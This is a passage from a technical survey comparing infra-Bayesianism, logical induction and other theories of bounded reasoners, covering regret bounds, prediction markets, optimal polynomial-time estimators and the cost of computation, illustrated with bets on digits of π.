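where r_t is the reward in round t and θ ranges over all the environments that are consistent with h. These include environments that change from round to round in response to what the agent has done.

If h guarantees an expected reward of 0.7 from some action, an agent has low regret on h when its average reward approaches or exceeds 0.7, even if another action would have earned 0.9. Several hypotheses can be true at once, as H1 and H2 are in the example with the light. If an agent has low regret on every true hypothesis, its average reward is at least about as high as the best of their guarantees.

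Appel and Kosoy's algorithm makes its forecasts with a simulated prediction market, an idea that comes partly from Garrabrant and colleagues. Each hypothesis has a bettor with a share of the wealth. The algorithm sets the odds so that the total wealth stays the same whatever the agent observes. If a hypothesis is true and the odds are far from every distribution it allows, its bettor makes a profit on average. No bettor can hold more than the total wealth, so these errors have to become rare. The error in each round is a squared distance between distributions, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged over the agent's possible actions. For n hypotheses, the total error over any number of rounds is at most ln(2n/δ) with probability 1 − δ, which is about 19 for a million hypotheses and δ = 0.01.

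Forecasts that are accurate in this sense can still be too optimistic. Suppose a hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7, the real reward is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against it. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

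The results also cover tasks with several steps, because an "action" can be a complete policy for an episode. For episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound over T episodes of

$$\tilde{O}\left(H\sqrt{S^3 A T}\right)$$

where the tilde means that the bound leaves out logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, the part of the bound that depends on T falls from 10,000 to 1,000, although the new bound grows faster with the number of states. Appel and Kosoy do not claim that their algorithm is efficient, and it remained an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret proportional to √T in this setting.

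Kosoy and Pathak have since found a polynomial-time algorithm for a simpler setting. The agent repeatedly chooses a point in a ball and observes an outcome in another ball, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations between the choice and the average outcome. The reward is also linear. The algorithm keeps a region of pairs of choices and average outcomes that it treats as possible. It makes the choice with the highest worst-case reward in that region, repeats it, and enlarges the region if the average outcome falls outside. Over T rounds, it needs to enlarge the region only about log T times. The agent may never fully learn the true hypothesis, but it does not need to learn about outcomes that never occur.

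This algorithm has regret of about T^(2/3), and a refined version reduces it to about √T. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that worked from their notes.

Small changes to this setting make the problem NP-hard. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all the probability distributions over a finite list. Finding the best choice is then hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis. This is discouraging for computational uncertainty, because if a program has finitely many possible outputs, the distributions over them form a simplex. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best choice is easy but learning is hard. The problem is tractable if the agent has only a short list of choices, because standard algorithms for adversarial environments then work.

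One could apply these theorems to computations by treating "run program r" as an action and its output as an observation. But the bounds count rounds of interaction, not computing time, and they do not separate mathematical evidence from physical evidence, which Kosoy's argument about P1 and P2 requires.

### A working implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes what it calls the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent stores its beliefs as a finite list of distributions, each with the scale factor and constant that the infra-Bayesian update needs. It compares a finite set of policies and selects the one with the best worst case. It handles only single-step decisions with finitely many outcomes, and it has no computer on which to run programs, so the experiments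 do not test Turing reinforcement learning.

When given a single distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems. In another test, one arm of a slot machine paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Either probability could change at every step. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed values would do the same.

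The most informative experiment has two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm pays better, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that always choose the action with the highest expected reward:

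| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and no better than one with the right prior. Its caution led to high regret when most worlds were safe. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such pulls, apparently almost every pull in the run.

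The researchers acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This does not contradict the theorems, because the experiment measures regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world, whereas Appel and Kosoy measure it against what a true hypothesis guarantees. An agent that always pulls the worse arm in a safe world can still meet Appel and Kosoy's standard.

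## How does logical induction handle the same uncertainty?

Logical induction mainly addresses uncertainty about computations, which the infra-Bayesian regret bounds do not cover. A logical inductor gives the sentence "the 10^100th digit of π is even" a single probability, such as 0.5, and revises it from day to day. Garrabrant and colleagues treat this probability as the price at which anyone can buy or sell a share that is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The prices are reasonable if no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

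De Finetti's test of coherence is much stricter than logical induction's, since it rejects every price for the digit except its true value. Garrabrant and colleagues restrict both what the traders can compute and what counts as beating the market.

### Prices, proofs and traders

On each day n, the reasoner publishes prices for a finite list of sentences. A separate "deductive process" supplies proved sentences as a computable sequence of finite sets, each containing the one before. In the standard example, the set for day n, D_n, contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) provable in at most n characters.

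In logical induction, a world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and obeys the rules for words like "and" and "not". Until the proof about the 10^100th digit arrives, the digit is even in some plausible worlds and odd in others, although one of the two is mathematically impossible. Kosoy and Appel's computational universes relax logic in a similar way, but logical induction keeps ruling out worlds as new proofs arrive.

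A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It has an amount of time that grows polynomially with n, and its orders can depend on all the prices up to and including that day's. Its net worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world. A trader exploits the market if the set

$$\left\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\right\}$$

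has a lower bound but no upper bound, where T_i is the trade on day i and W(·) is its value in world W. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 0.5 every day and its proof arrives on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. By day 9 it has spent 4.50, so its worst plausible net worth is −4.50. From day 10, every share is worth 1 in all plausible worlds, and on day 1,000 the trader is ahead by 500. Its gains have no limit, so a logical inductor could not produce these prices.

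A trader whose code happens to contain the correct parity of the 10^100th digit can also make money by buying shares at 0.5 before the parity is proved. But a logical inductor's price approaches the true value after that, so the trader's total gain on this sentence is finite. A price of 0.5 for one uncomputed digit therefore passes this test, although it fails de Finetti's.

Traders can profit even from sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30, for a total of 5. If the deductive process then proves "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least 10 in every plausible world. Traders could therefore exploit a market that kept offering these prices.

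### How the algorithm finds its prices

The prices have to withstand traders that react to them. Suppose a trader buys one share when the price is below 0.5 and sells one when it is 0.5 or above. This trader trades at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such behaviour by requiring each order to be a continuous function of the prices. A trader that orders 0.6 − p shares at price p, where a negative order is a sale, meets this requirement and does not trade when p is 0.6.

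To find such a price for many sentences at once, the construction adds the trader's order to each price and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

$$p'(\varphi) = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p(\varphi) + T(p)[\varphi])\big)$$

Here T(p)[φ] is the number of shares of φ that the trader orders at prices p. This rule is a continuous map from a cube to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys each sentence at 1, sells it at 0 or does not trade it, so it cannot profit in any world. The algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) on day n, so the trader's total gain over all days is less than 1.

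This only deals with one trader, so the algorithm combines all the polynomial-time traders into one. It numbers them and makes a copy of trader k for every whole-number budget b. The copy reduces its orders whenever it could otherwise lose more than b in a plausible world. The algorithm gives this copy a weight of 2^(−k−b), adds up the weighted orders of all the copies, and sets prices against the total. Trader k joins on day k, which keeps the calculation finite.

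The copies together can lose at most 2, because

$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

The combined trader gains less than 1, so each copy's weighted gain is less than 3, and its gain before weighting is less than 3 × 2^(k+b). A trader that exploited the market would stay within some budget b. Its copy with that budget would place the same orders from day k onwards and gain without limit, which would break this bound. The bound is finite for every trader but can be very large. For the hundredth trader with a budget of 1, it is about 7.6 × 10^30.

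### What a logical inductor learns

Every price converges, because if the price of a sentence kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain 0.2 each time. In the limit, the prices form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. The reasoner becomes logically omniscient, but only after infinite time. A sentence that the axioms leave undecided has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1.

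Convergence alone is a weak property. A reasoner that priced every theorem at 0 until its proof arrived, and at 1 afterwards, would also converge to the right answers. Garrabrant and colleagues prove something more useful about the period before the proofs arrive. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on be theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time. Then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\varphi_n) = 1$$

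where P_n(φ_n) is the price of the nth theorem on day n.

Let φ_n be the claim that the slow and fast primality tests from the example of the machine with a light agree on 10^n + 1. Writing φ_n down takes almost no time, but for n = 60 the slow test might need about 10^30 divisions. Even if the only proof of each claim is a record of running both tests, for large enough n the reasoner prices φ_n close to 1 by day n, long before that proof could appear. If the prices kept returning to 0.9, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect the 0.1 profit and start again, never risking more than 1.

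The prices also come to reflect relations between programs. Take again a third program that returns 1 exactly when two others return different outputs. In every consistent world, its output is at least the difference between the other two outputs and at most their sum. For a long series of such triples, the prices eventually satisfy the same inequalities, up to a vanishing error. If the reasoner gives the first two programs probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 of returning 1, it has to give the third a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. Kosoy and Appel's formalism needs a separate hypothesis to enforce this relation, whereas a logical inductor learns it from the deductive process.

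Logical induction also doesn't have to assign a made-up output to programs that never halt. If a program never halts but the axioms cannot prove this, the price of "this program halts" stays above 0, even in the limit. But for any computable function f, the price on day n of "this program halts within f(n) steps" goes to 0 as n grows.

The result about pseudorandom sequences bears most directly on the digits of π. Let φ_n be "the 10^n-th digit of π is even". Suppose that half of these sentences are true in the long run, and that the same holds for any selection a polynomial-time procedure can make from them using the market's prices. Then P_n(φ_n) approaches 0.5. If the price kept returning to 0.4, a trader that bought only at those times would win half its bets and gain about 0.1 per share on average. The price of each sentence still goes to 0 or 1 once the reasoner has had time to settle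 it.

Unlike an infra-Bayesian agent, a logical inductor does not need a hypothesis that the digits are coin tosses, because its list of traders includes every polynomial-time strategy for profiting from a wrong frequency.

Even good prices can look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true if a particular remote digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner that cannot predict the digits should price each sentence at about 0.5. But if the cluster of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the cluster of 10,000 then turns out false, at least 90% are false. The general theorem therefore ensures only that the average error returns to near zero infinitely often. The average error converges to zero, however, on selections of sentences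 where a polynomial-time procedure can check each answer before the next prediction.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* proves that this kind of average error converges on every sequence of bits, as long as the number of bits in the average keeps growing. The theorem's predictor sees each bit before it forecasts the next, but a reasoner about long computations often has to make many more predictions before it learns the outcome of the first.

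### Why the guarantees say little about one digit

Almost all of these results describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that you could set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on the 23rd day and it would still be a logical inductor. The same is true for any finite number of days. The criterion therefore implies nothing about the price of a given sentence on a given day. "The 10^100th digit is even" is the hundredth sentence in the series above, and nobody knows whether the prices would have settled by then, so logical induction gives no guarantee to an agent that has to make one bet on that digit.

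The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It searches for prices by brute force, and a hundred sentences priced to the nearest hundredth have about 10^200 possible lists of prices. To enforce the traders' budgets, it also has to work out which combinations of truth values are still plausible, and the method in the proof checks them one by one. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

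A logical inductor assigns probabilities to more and more sentences, whether or not a decision depends on them, so it does not choose what to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not meet Savage's demand for an account of the time and effort that thinking takes.

### One forecast from many incomplete hypotheses

Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* adapts the market construction to incomplete hypotheses, which are convex sets of distributions. The forecaster predicts a sequence of observations, which can be random, instead of pricing logical sentences. Gamblers replace the traders, and each hypothesis has its own gamblers.

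A gambler bets on some function β of the observations. If the forecast is the distribution F and the observations turn out to be x, the gambler receives

$$\beta(x) - E_F[\beta]$$

The bet is fair if the forecast is right, because its average payoff under F is zero.

Suppose one hypothesis is that the next bit is 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If the forecast is 0.3, a gambler can buy a ticket for 0.3 that pays 1 when the bit is 1. The ticket pays at least 0.4 on average under every distribution in the set, so the expected profit is at least 0.1. If the forecast is 0.7, the gambler can make the opposite bet. But if the forecast is 0.45, no bet is profitable under every distribution in the set, so the gambler doesn't bet. The Hahn–Banach separation theorem, a standard result in geometry, shows that a profitable bet exists whenever the forecast lies outside a closed convex set.

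These gamblers follow a rule much like maximin, since they bet only when the lower expectation of their profit is positive. The market sets its forecast so that the gamblers make no profit in total. As in Appel and Kosoy's later prediction market, this makes the forecast converge to every true hypothesis on the list with probability 1. This holds even if an adversary who sees the forecasts chooses the true distribution, as long as the choice stays within the set.

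In Kosoy's examples, a hypothesis can specify very little. In one, every second bit copies the bit before it, and nothing constrains the others. The forecaster's probability that a future pair will match approaches 1 for any fixed number of pairs ahead. In another, a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, but with probability 0.3 it reports one of the three at random instead of the true state. Each value therefore has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is observing. The set of distributions that meet this condition is a usable hypothesis, although it includes no theory of what the sensor observes.

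Convergence here requires a measure of distance between forecasts that gives enough weight to the near future. If the measure gives most of its weight to the first few observations, any two forecasts that agree about a long past count as close, whatever they predict next. Kosoy therefore lets the measure change over time, and the choice of measure determines how far ahead the forecasts have to be reliable.

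The theorem shows that such a forecaster exists, but it gives no rate of convergence, and the paper sets computational cost aside. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* adds a rate for a narrower class of hypotheses, in which a program computes a lower and an upper limit for the probability that the next bit is 1. If d_t is the distance from the forecast to the permitted interval at step t, then

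$$2\,E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\right] \le (K + C)\ln 2$$

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the limits and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, however long the sequence is.

The proof compares the predictor with a modified version that makes the same forecasts when they lie in the interval and otherwise moves them to the nearest endpoint. The predictor gives this version some weight from the start, which limits how much the version can outperform it in total. The proof needs a reflective oracle because the modified version has to compute the original predictor's forecasts.

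The market can therefore output a single distribution even though the gamblers' hypotheses are sets of distributions. The gamblers need sets because a gambler whose hypothesis covers only some features of the world has nothing to bet on when the forecast matches the hypothesis on those features.

But the theorem allows any forecast within the set. Suppose the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 is the only true hypothesis on the list. One forecaster could announce 0.41 forever and another 0.59, and both would satisfy the theorem. Now suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 2 if the next bit is 1. An agent that trusts 0.59 expects to gain 0.18 and buys, while one that trusts 0.41 expects to lose 0.18 and declines. The hypothesis supports neither estimate. An agent that kept the set would calculate a lower expectation of −0.2 and decline, knowing that its hypotheses don't guarantee a profit.

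### Can beliefs change through thought alone?

Demski and Kosoy discussed the relation between the two theories online after Kosoy proposed Turing reinforcement learning. Demski defended radical probabilism, the view that a rational change of belief need not be a Bayesian update on any proposition. He gave the example of someone who sleeps on a question and wakes with a firmer opinion, but can't name anything new they learned. A Bayesian has to call this change irrational or assume there was hidden evidence. Demski wanted a theory in which the change can be rational without that assumption.

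In logical induction, prices change as traders find new patterns, and nobody has to identify a proposition that the reasoner learned. The logical induction criterion requires only that no trader in a certain class can exploit the prices. Demski liked this because it describes a large space of rational ways to change one's mind without specifying what happens inside the reasoner. He objected that Turing reinforcement learning still uses the infra-Bayesian update, which a rational agent might not always need.

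Kosoy replied that a radical change of belief is equivalent to an update on secret evidence. In her design, this evidence is the output of the programs the agent runs.

Demski accepted that one can describe the changes this way, but preferred a theory that treats the source of the evidence as a black box. He then asked whether Kosoy's agent could imitate any radical reasoner by running a program for it and adopting the hypothesis "trust this program". Kosoy was fairly sure it could, but added that an agent with only hypotheses of this kind would need too much data and computation, so it should combine black-box programs with hypotheses whose structure it can use.

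If Kosoy is right, her framework can represent every change of belief that Demski wants to allow. The remaining dispute is over whether resistance to exploitation is the right standard for judging those changes. Kosoy asked why an agent should care about traders who could exploit it if its environment and goals make the trades impossible. She thinks standards for belief should follow from what helps an agent achieve its goals. Demski conceded that this was a weakness, but defended the standard by pointing to the many appealing properties that follow from it. He also hoped for a formal connection to more practical criteria.

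Kosoy replied more bluntly to the reader who raised the objection from pseudorandom numbers. She wrote that logical induction has no interesting guarantees in reinforcement learning and does not solve the problems for which she and Appel designed infra-Bayesianism. For example, suppose an agent uses a logical inductor's prices to choose between the two arms of a slot machine, and the prices wrongly imply that the second arm rarely pays. The agent never pulls that arm, so bets on what it would have paid are never settled. A trader who knows the prices are wrong therefore cannot exploit them, and the agent can keep losing reward.

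This is a good reason not to use exploitation as the only standard for an agent that acts, but it makes what Garrabrant and colleagues proved about computations no less valuable. An agent that has to predict a slow program benefits from learning that a fast one gives the same answers, whether or not anybody trades on that fact. There is an infra-Bayesian argument that an agent could learn this, but no infra-Bayesian theorem of similar generality.

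The two also disagreed about which goals a theory should allow. Demski's example was an agent that wants to press a button at some point and does not care when. It can always put this off, so it might never press the button. He argued informally that an agent guided by a logical inductor would press it, because otherwise the inductor would keep assigning some probability to "I will never press it", and pressing the button today would look better than waiting.

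Kosoy asked for a rigorous theorem and doubted that utility functions should refer to infinitely many moments. Her computational universes also leave out open conjectures, to which a logical inductor can assign probabilities.

Demski also observed that infra-Bayesian agents do not "respect logic", meaning that they do not automatically give probability 1 to statements with short proofs. This matters for Troll Bridge, a puzzle about an agent that reasons about its own choice. But he did not claim that this leads to bad decisions, and said he probably could not name a decision problem on which an infra-Bayesian agent would do poorly.

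### A market with two prices

Demski suspected that some broader theory contains both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism, and he did not think that the first improves on the second in every respect. He suggested a market with a spread, in which the buying price of a share is higher than the selling price. For a sentence about a digit of π, a selling price of 0.4 and a buying price of 0.6 would express the same uncertainty as a probability interval from 0.4 to 0.6. Thinking could then narrow the spread as well as move it. Demski added that an interval captures only part of what an infra-Bayesian hypothesis contains, and he was not sure what formalism could unify the two theories.

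Apparently nobody has built such a market. Kosoy's 2017 forecaster comes close in that its gamblers buy below one price and sell above another, but the market itself has a single price. The prediction market in Appel and Kosoy's work on regret bounds also has a single price.

One obstacle is that resistance to exploitation is too weak a requirement when there are separate buying and selling prices. A market that always sells shares at 1 and buys them at 0 can never lose money, so it would satisfy the logical induction criterion without learning anything. A reasoner with a single price can't avoid exploitation by refusing to commit. A theory with two prices would need another requirement that makes the reasoner narrow the spread between them when it can. Kosoy's demand that beliefs help an agent earn reward might provide one, because an agent that never bets misses the gains that a true hypothesis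 guarantees.

As they stand, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | Logical induction | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One probability for each sentence, revised daily | A policy, chosen by the worst case within each hypothesis |
| Guarantee | No polynomial-time trader gains without limit at bounded risk | Low regret compared with what any true, learnable hypothesis guarantees |
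| Scope of the proofs | Computations and other logical facts, mostly in the limit | Results of actions, often with explicit rates, but not computations |
| Cost | Computable, but only by a brute-force search that is far too slow | Polynomial time for some simple classes of hypotheses, NP-hard for others |
| Pseudorandom sequences | Probabilities approach the observed frequency | The agent bets as if on coin tosses if its prior gives that hypothesis enough weight |
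| Dependence on utility | None | None in the initial hypotheses, but the worst-case distribution and the update both depend on payoffs |

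## What do theories of bounded reasoners offer instead?

One very short program prints "even" and another prints "odd", so one of them gives the parity of the 10^100th digit of π without any calculation. If a theory's advice is to use the best program for this question, it doesn't help an agent that can't tell which one is right. A theory of bounded reasoners has to judge an agent by what it can compute, without giving credit to programs that are right by luck. Researchers have done this by averaging over many questions, by following an agent through an endless series of decisions, and by giving the agent probabilities for whether each program is right. All three approaches use precise numbers instead of credal sets.

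### The best estimate in polynomial time

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a bet on a car's number plate. A friend sees the number 7614829, claims that it is composite, and offers odds of 10 to 1 to anyone who thinks it is prime. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, which is about 6.3% here. The number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and each of these facts raises the probability:

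$$0.063 \times 2 \times \tfrac{3}{2} \times \tfrac{5}{4} \approx 0.24$$

Kosoy rounds the first factor to 0.06 and gets 22%. The bet is worth taking at any probability above 1/11, so the bettor should accept, but the bettor loses because 7614829 is 271 × 28,099. Dividing by 7, 11 and 13 as well would have raised the estimate to about 33%, and dividing by 271 would have lowered it to 0%. The plate contained all the information from the start, so the estimate depends on how much arithmetic the bettor has done.

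To make this precise, let L be the set of questions whose answer is yes, and let χ_L(x) be 1 if x is in L and 0 otherwise. For each size k, a distribution D^k gives the chance of meeting each question. An estimator P reads a question and returns a number in time polynomial in k. It is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

$$E_{x \sim D^k}\big[(P(k,x) - \chi_L(x))^2\big] \le E_{x \sim D^k}\big[(Q(k,x) - \chi_L(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k)$$

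where ε is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/k^d for every fixed d.

Under squared error, the best probability to announce is the true frequency. Suppose the answer is yes for 24% of the questions, and no fast program can tell which ones. Announcing q every time gives an average squared error of 0.24 × 0.76 + (q − 0.24)², which is smallest when q is 0.24.

Primality is a poor example for this definition because polynomial-time tests for it exist, so the optimal estimator returns almost exactly 0 or 1. A better example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Each question is about one bit of a random secret number, given the function's output for that number. Kosoy shows that, if one-way functions exist, there are questions of this kind for which always answering 1/2 is optimal.

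The answer of 1/2 depends on the distribution of questions. If whoever sets the questions secretly discards half of those whose answer is no, the optimal estimate becomes 2/3, even for a question that was also in the original list.

This averaging has no effect if there is only one question of each size. Let the question for size k be whether the 10^k-th digit of π is even. Announcing 0.5 always gives a squared error of 0.25. A program that always announces 1 has no error when the digit is even, and one that always announces 0 has no error when it is odd, so at least one of them beats 0.5 by 0.25 infinitely often, which the definition does not allow. Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator for such a series must be almost perfect. If no polynomial-time algorithm can compute these digits, the series has no optimal estimator, though a logical inductor could still settle on 0.5 for it.

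Where optimal estimators exist, they behave much like probabilities. Under some technical conditions, they are well calibrated. For example, among questions with estimates between 20% and 30%, about 20% to 30% have the answer yes. Estimates for mutually exclusive answers add up, and any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ very little on average. Some conditional estimates are meaningful even when the condition is false, as long as its falsehood is hard enough to discover.

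The distribution of questions therefore takes the place of a credal set, and somebody has to supply it. A bettor who doesn't know how the friend selects number plates might still want a credal set over the ways of selecting them. The theory also gives estimates but no rule for acting on them, so it provides no specific guidance on irreversible decisions.

Finding an optimal estimator can be difficult too. To show that an estimator is optimal, one has to prove that no fast program does better. Kosoy gives a general construction that meets a weaker standard of optimality. It applies to problems where one can quickly generate random questions with unbiased estimates of their answers. The construction tries every program of up to l bits on l^4 sample questions and uses the one with the smallest error. For programs of up to 20 bits, this already takes more than 300 billion runs. The method would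 work for the one-way function, because one can choose the secret number first, but nobody knows a fast way to generate the samples for remote digits of π.

### Promises that an agent has to test

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) replaces the distribution of questions with a single infinite sequence of decisions. In round t, the agent sees a finite list of options, chooses one, announces an estimate e_t of its reward, and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The theory does not need to specify what reward the other options would have given.

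In their main example, the agent chooses between a ticket that pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and a sure payment x_t. Suppose x_t alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. If the digits look like coin tosses to the agent, it should choose the ticket when x_t is 0.3 and the payment when x_t is 0.6. This earns 0.55 on average, compared with 0.5 for always choosing the ticket and 0.45 for always choosing the payment.

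The theory requires that the agent does not overestimate its rewards in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

This requirement doesn't constrain the agent's choices. An agent that always took the sure payment and estimated it correctly would satisfy it.

The theory therefore also requires the agent to consider a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In every round, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent tests a hypothesis by following its recommendation, and the hypothesis's record is the total reward from these tests minus the total promised. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent has to keep testing it, and the hypothesis's record has to fall without limit, which gives the agent evidence for rejecting those promises.

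Three hypotheses are enough for the bets on digits:

| Hypothesis | Recommended option | Promise | Average change in record per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Payment | x_t | 0 |
| Modest | Ticket | 0.49 | +0.01 |
| Boastful | Ticket | 0.9 | −0.4 |

The safe hypothesis always keeps its promise, so its record never falls, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x_t. The modest hypothesis gains on average, so the estimate must also reach 0.49. The same argument applies to promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the limit the agent estimates at least 0.5 when the payment is 0.3 and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must earn at least 0.55 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by making the right choice in nearly every round. The boastful hypothesis doesn't prevent this, because the agent can test it less and less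 often as its record falls.

Oesterheld and colleagues satisfy both requirements with an auction. The algorithm keeps an account for each hypothesis. In each round, each hypothesis's bid is the smaller of its promised reward and its account balance. The agent follows the recommendation of the hypothesis with the highest bid and uses that bid as its estimate. The algorithm then subtracts the bid from that hypothesis's account and adds the reward received, so a hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money.

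The algorithm also gives every hypothesis a small allowance, so that even one with a bad record eventually has enough to be tested again. For example, hypothesis i could receive 1/(t·i²) in round t. Each hypothesis's total allowance then grows without limit over time, but the allowances for all hypotheses in round t add up to only about 1.64/t. Since no balance can fall below zero, the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance given out. After a million rounds, that limit is about 24, or 0.000024 per round.

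The allowance can take a very long time to have any effect. With this schedule, the hundredth hypothesis would need about 10^2171 rounds before its allowance alone covered a bid of 0.5. If the allowance fell as 1/√t instead of 1/t, about six million rounds would be enough, but the agent could then overestimate by as much as 0.0033 per round over the first million.

More generally, the same reasoning shows that if the agent can quickly compute a number L_t in every round and quickly identify an option whose reward is at least L_t, its long-run average reward will be at least the average of L_t. If instead no test within a certain time limit can distinguish an option's rewards from random ones, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of those rewards.

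The guarantee resembles Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds, and in both theories a hypothesis can leave most of the world undescribed. The promise replaces the lower expectation, but it needs only a good record, not a set of distributions. The guarantee also covers rewards that depend on long computations, for which infra-Bayesianism has no regret theorem. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the same amount is not enough.

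The theory also deals with the slot machine example, where an agent guided by a logical inductor might never pull the better arm. If a hypothesis recommends that arm and predicts a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent has to try it.

This need for testing makes the theory a poor guide to irreversible decisions. It is also myopic by design, because the agent learns to maximise only the current round's reward. Suppose pulling a lever gives a reward of 0.6 once and reduces all later rewards to 0, while leaving it alone gives 0.5 every round. Under the theory, pulling the lever is the better choice. A maximin agent that considered all future rewards could leave the lever alone without ever testing it, if one of its hypotheses described the danger.

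The theory doesn't help with an isolated bet either. Oesterheld and colleagues say that the agent must eventually value remote binary digits at 1/2 but need not do so at the start. They add that people could not, in practice, use any theory to decide what odds to accept on an open conjecture such as Goldbach's (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes).

### Paying for computation

Oesterheld and colleagues contrast their theory with bounded optimality, Stuart Russell and colleagues' idea that the rational agent is the best program in a limited set. The designer then has to find that program, which is generally hard. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, also compare whole programs, but they make the choice of program the agent's own decision. The value of a program M is

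$$U(M) = \sum_{s,t} \Pr(s,t)\; u\big(s,\ t,\ O(M,s,t),\ C(M,s,t)\big)$$

where t is the program's input, s is the state of the world, O is the program's output, and C is its cost. The cost can be running time, memory or the difficulty of thinking of the program.

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) apply this to an agent asked whether a random odd number between 2^100 and 2^101 is prime. The agent gains 2 for a correct answer, loses 1,000 for a wrong one, and gains 1 for passing. Running a real primality test subtracts 2 from the payoff, while printing a fixed answer subtracts nothing. About 2.9% of these odd numbers are prime, so always answering "composite" has an expected payoff of about −27. Testing has a net payoff of 0, so the agent should pass and gain 1.

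But if the agent chooses its program after seeing the number, the best program just prints the right answer. This is the same problem as the lucky program for the digit of π. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) solves it by adding states in which a composite number counts as prime, or in which a program takes longer than it really does. These states are mathematically impossible, like most of Kosoy and Appel's computational universes. The agent has an ordinary probability distribution over them, so it can be unsure which answer is right.

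An agent can therefore use the theory to decide a single question, such as whether to bet that the 10^100th digit of π is even, or to weigh an irreversible decision. But in both cases the theory takes the agent's probabilities as given, so it doesn't explain why the probability of "even" should be 0.5.

When an agent has limited time to compute, information can be valuable because it shortens a calculation. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret worth $1,000,000 in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. The agent has time to try 2^20 combinations, so it has about a one in a million chance of opening the safe, and its attempt is worth about $0.95. If it learns the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination and be sure of getting the $1,000,000. The standard calculation of the value of information gives those 20 digits no value, because they don't change the probability of any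 particular secret.

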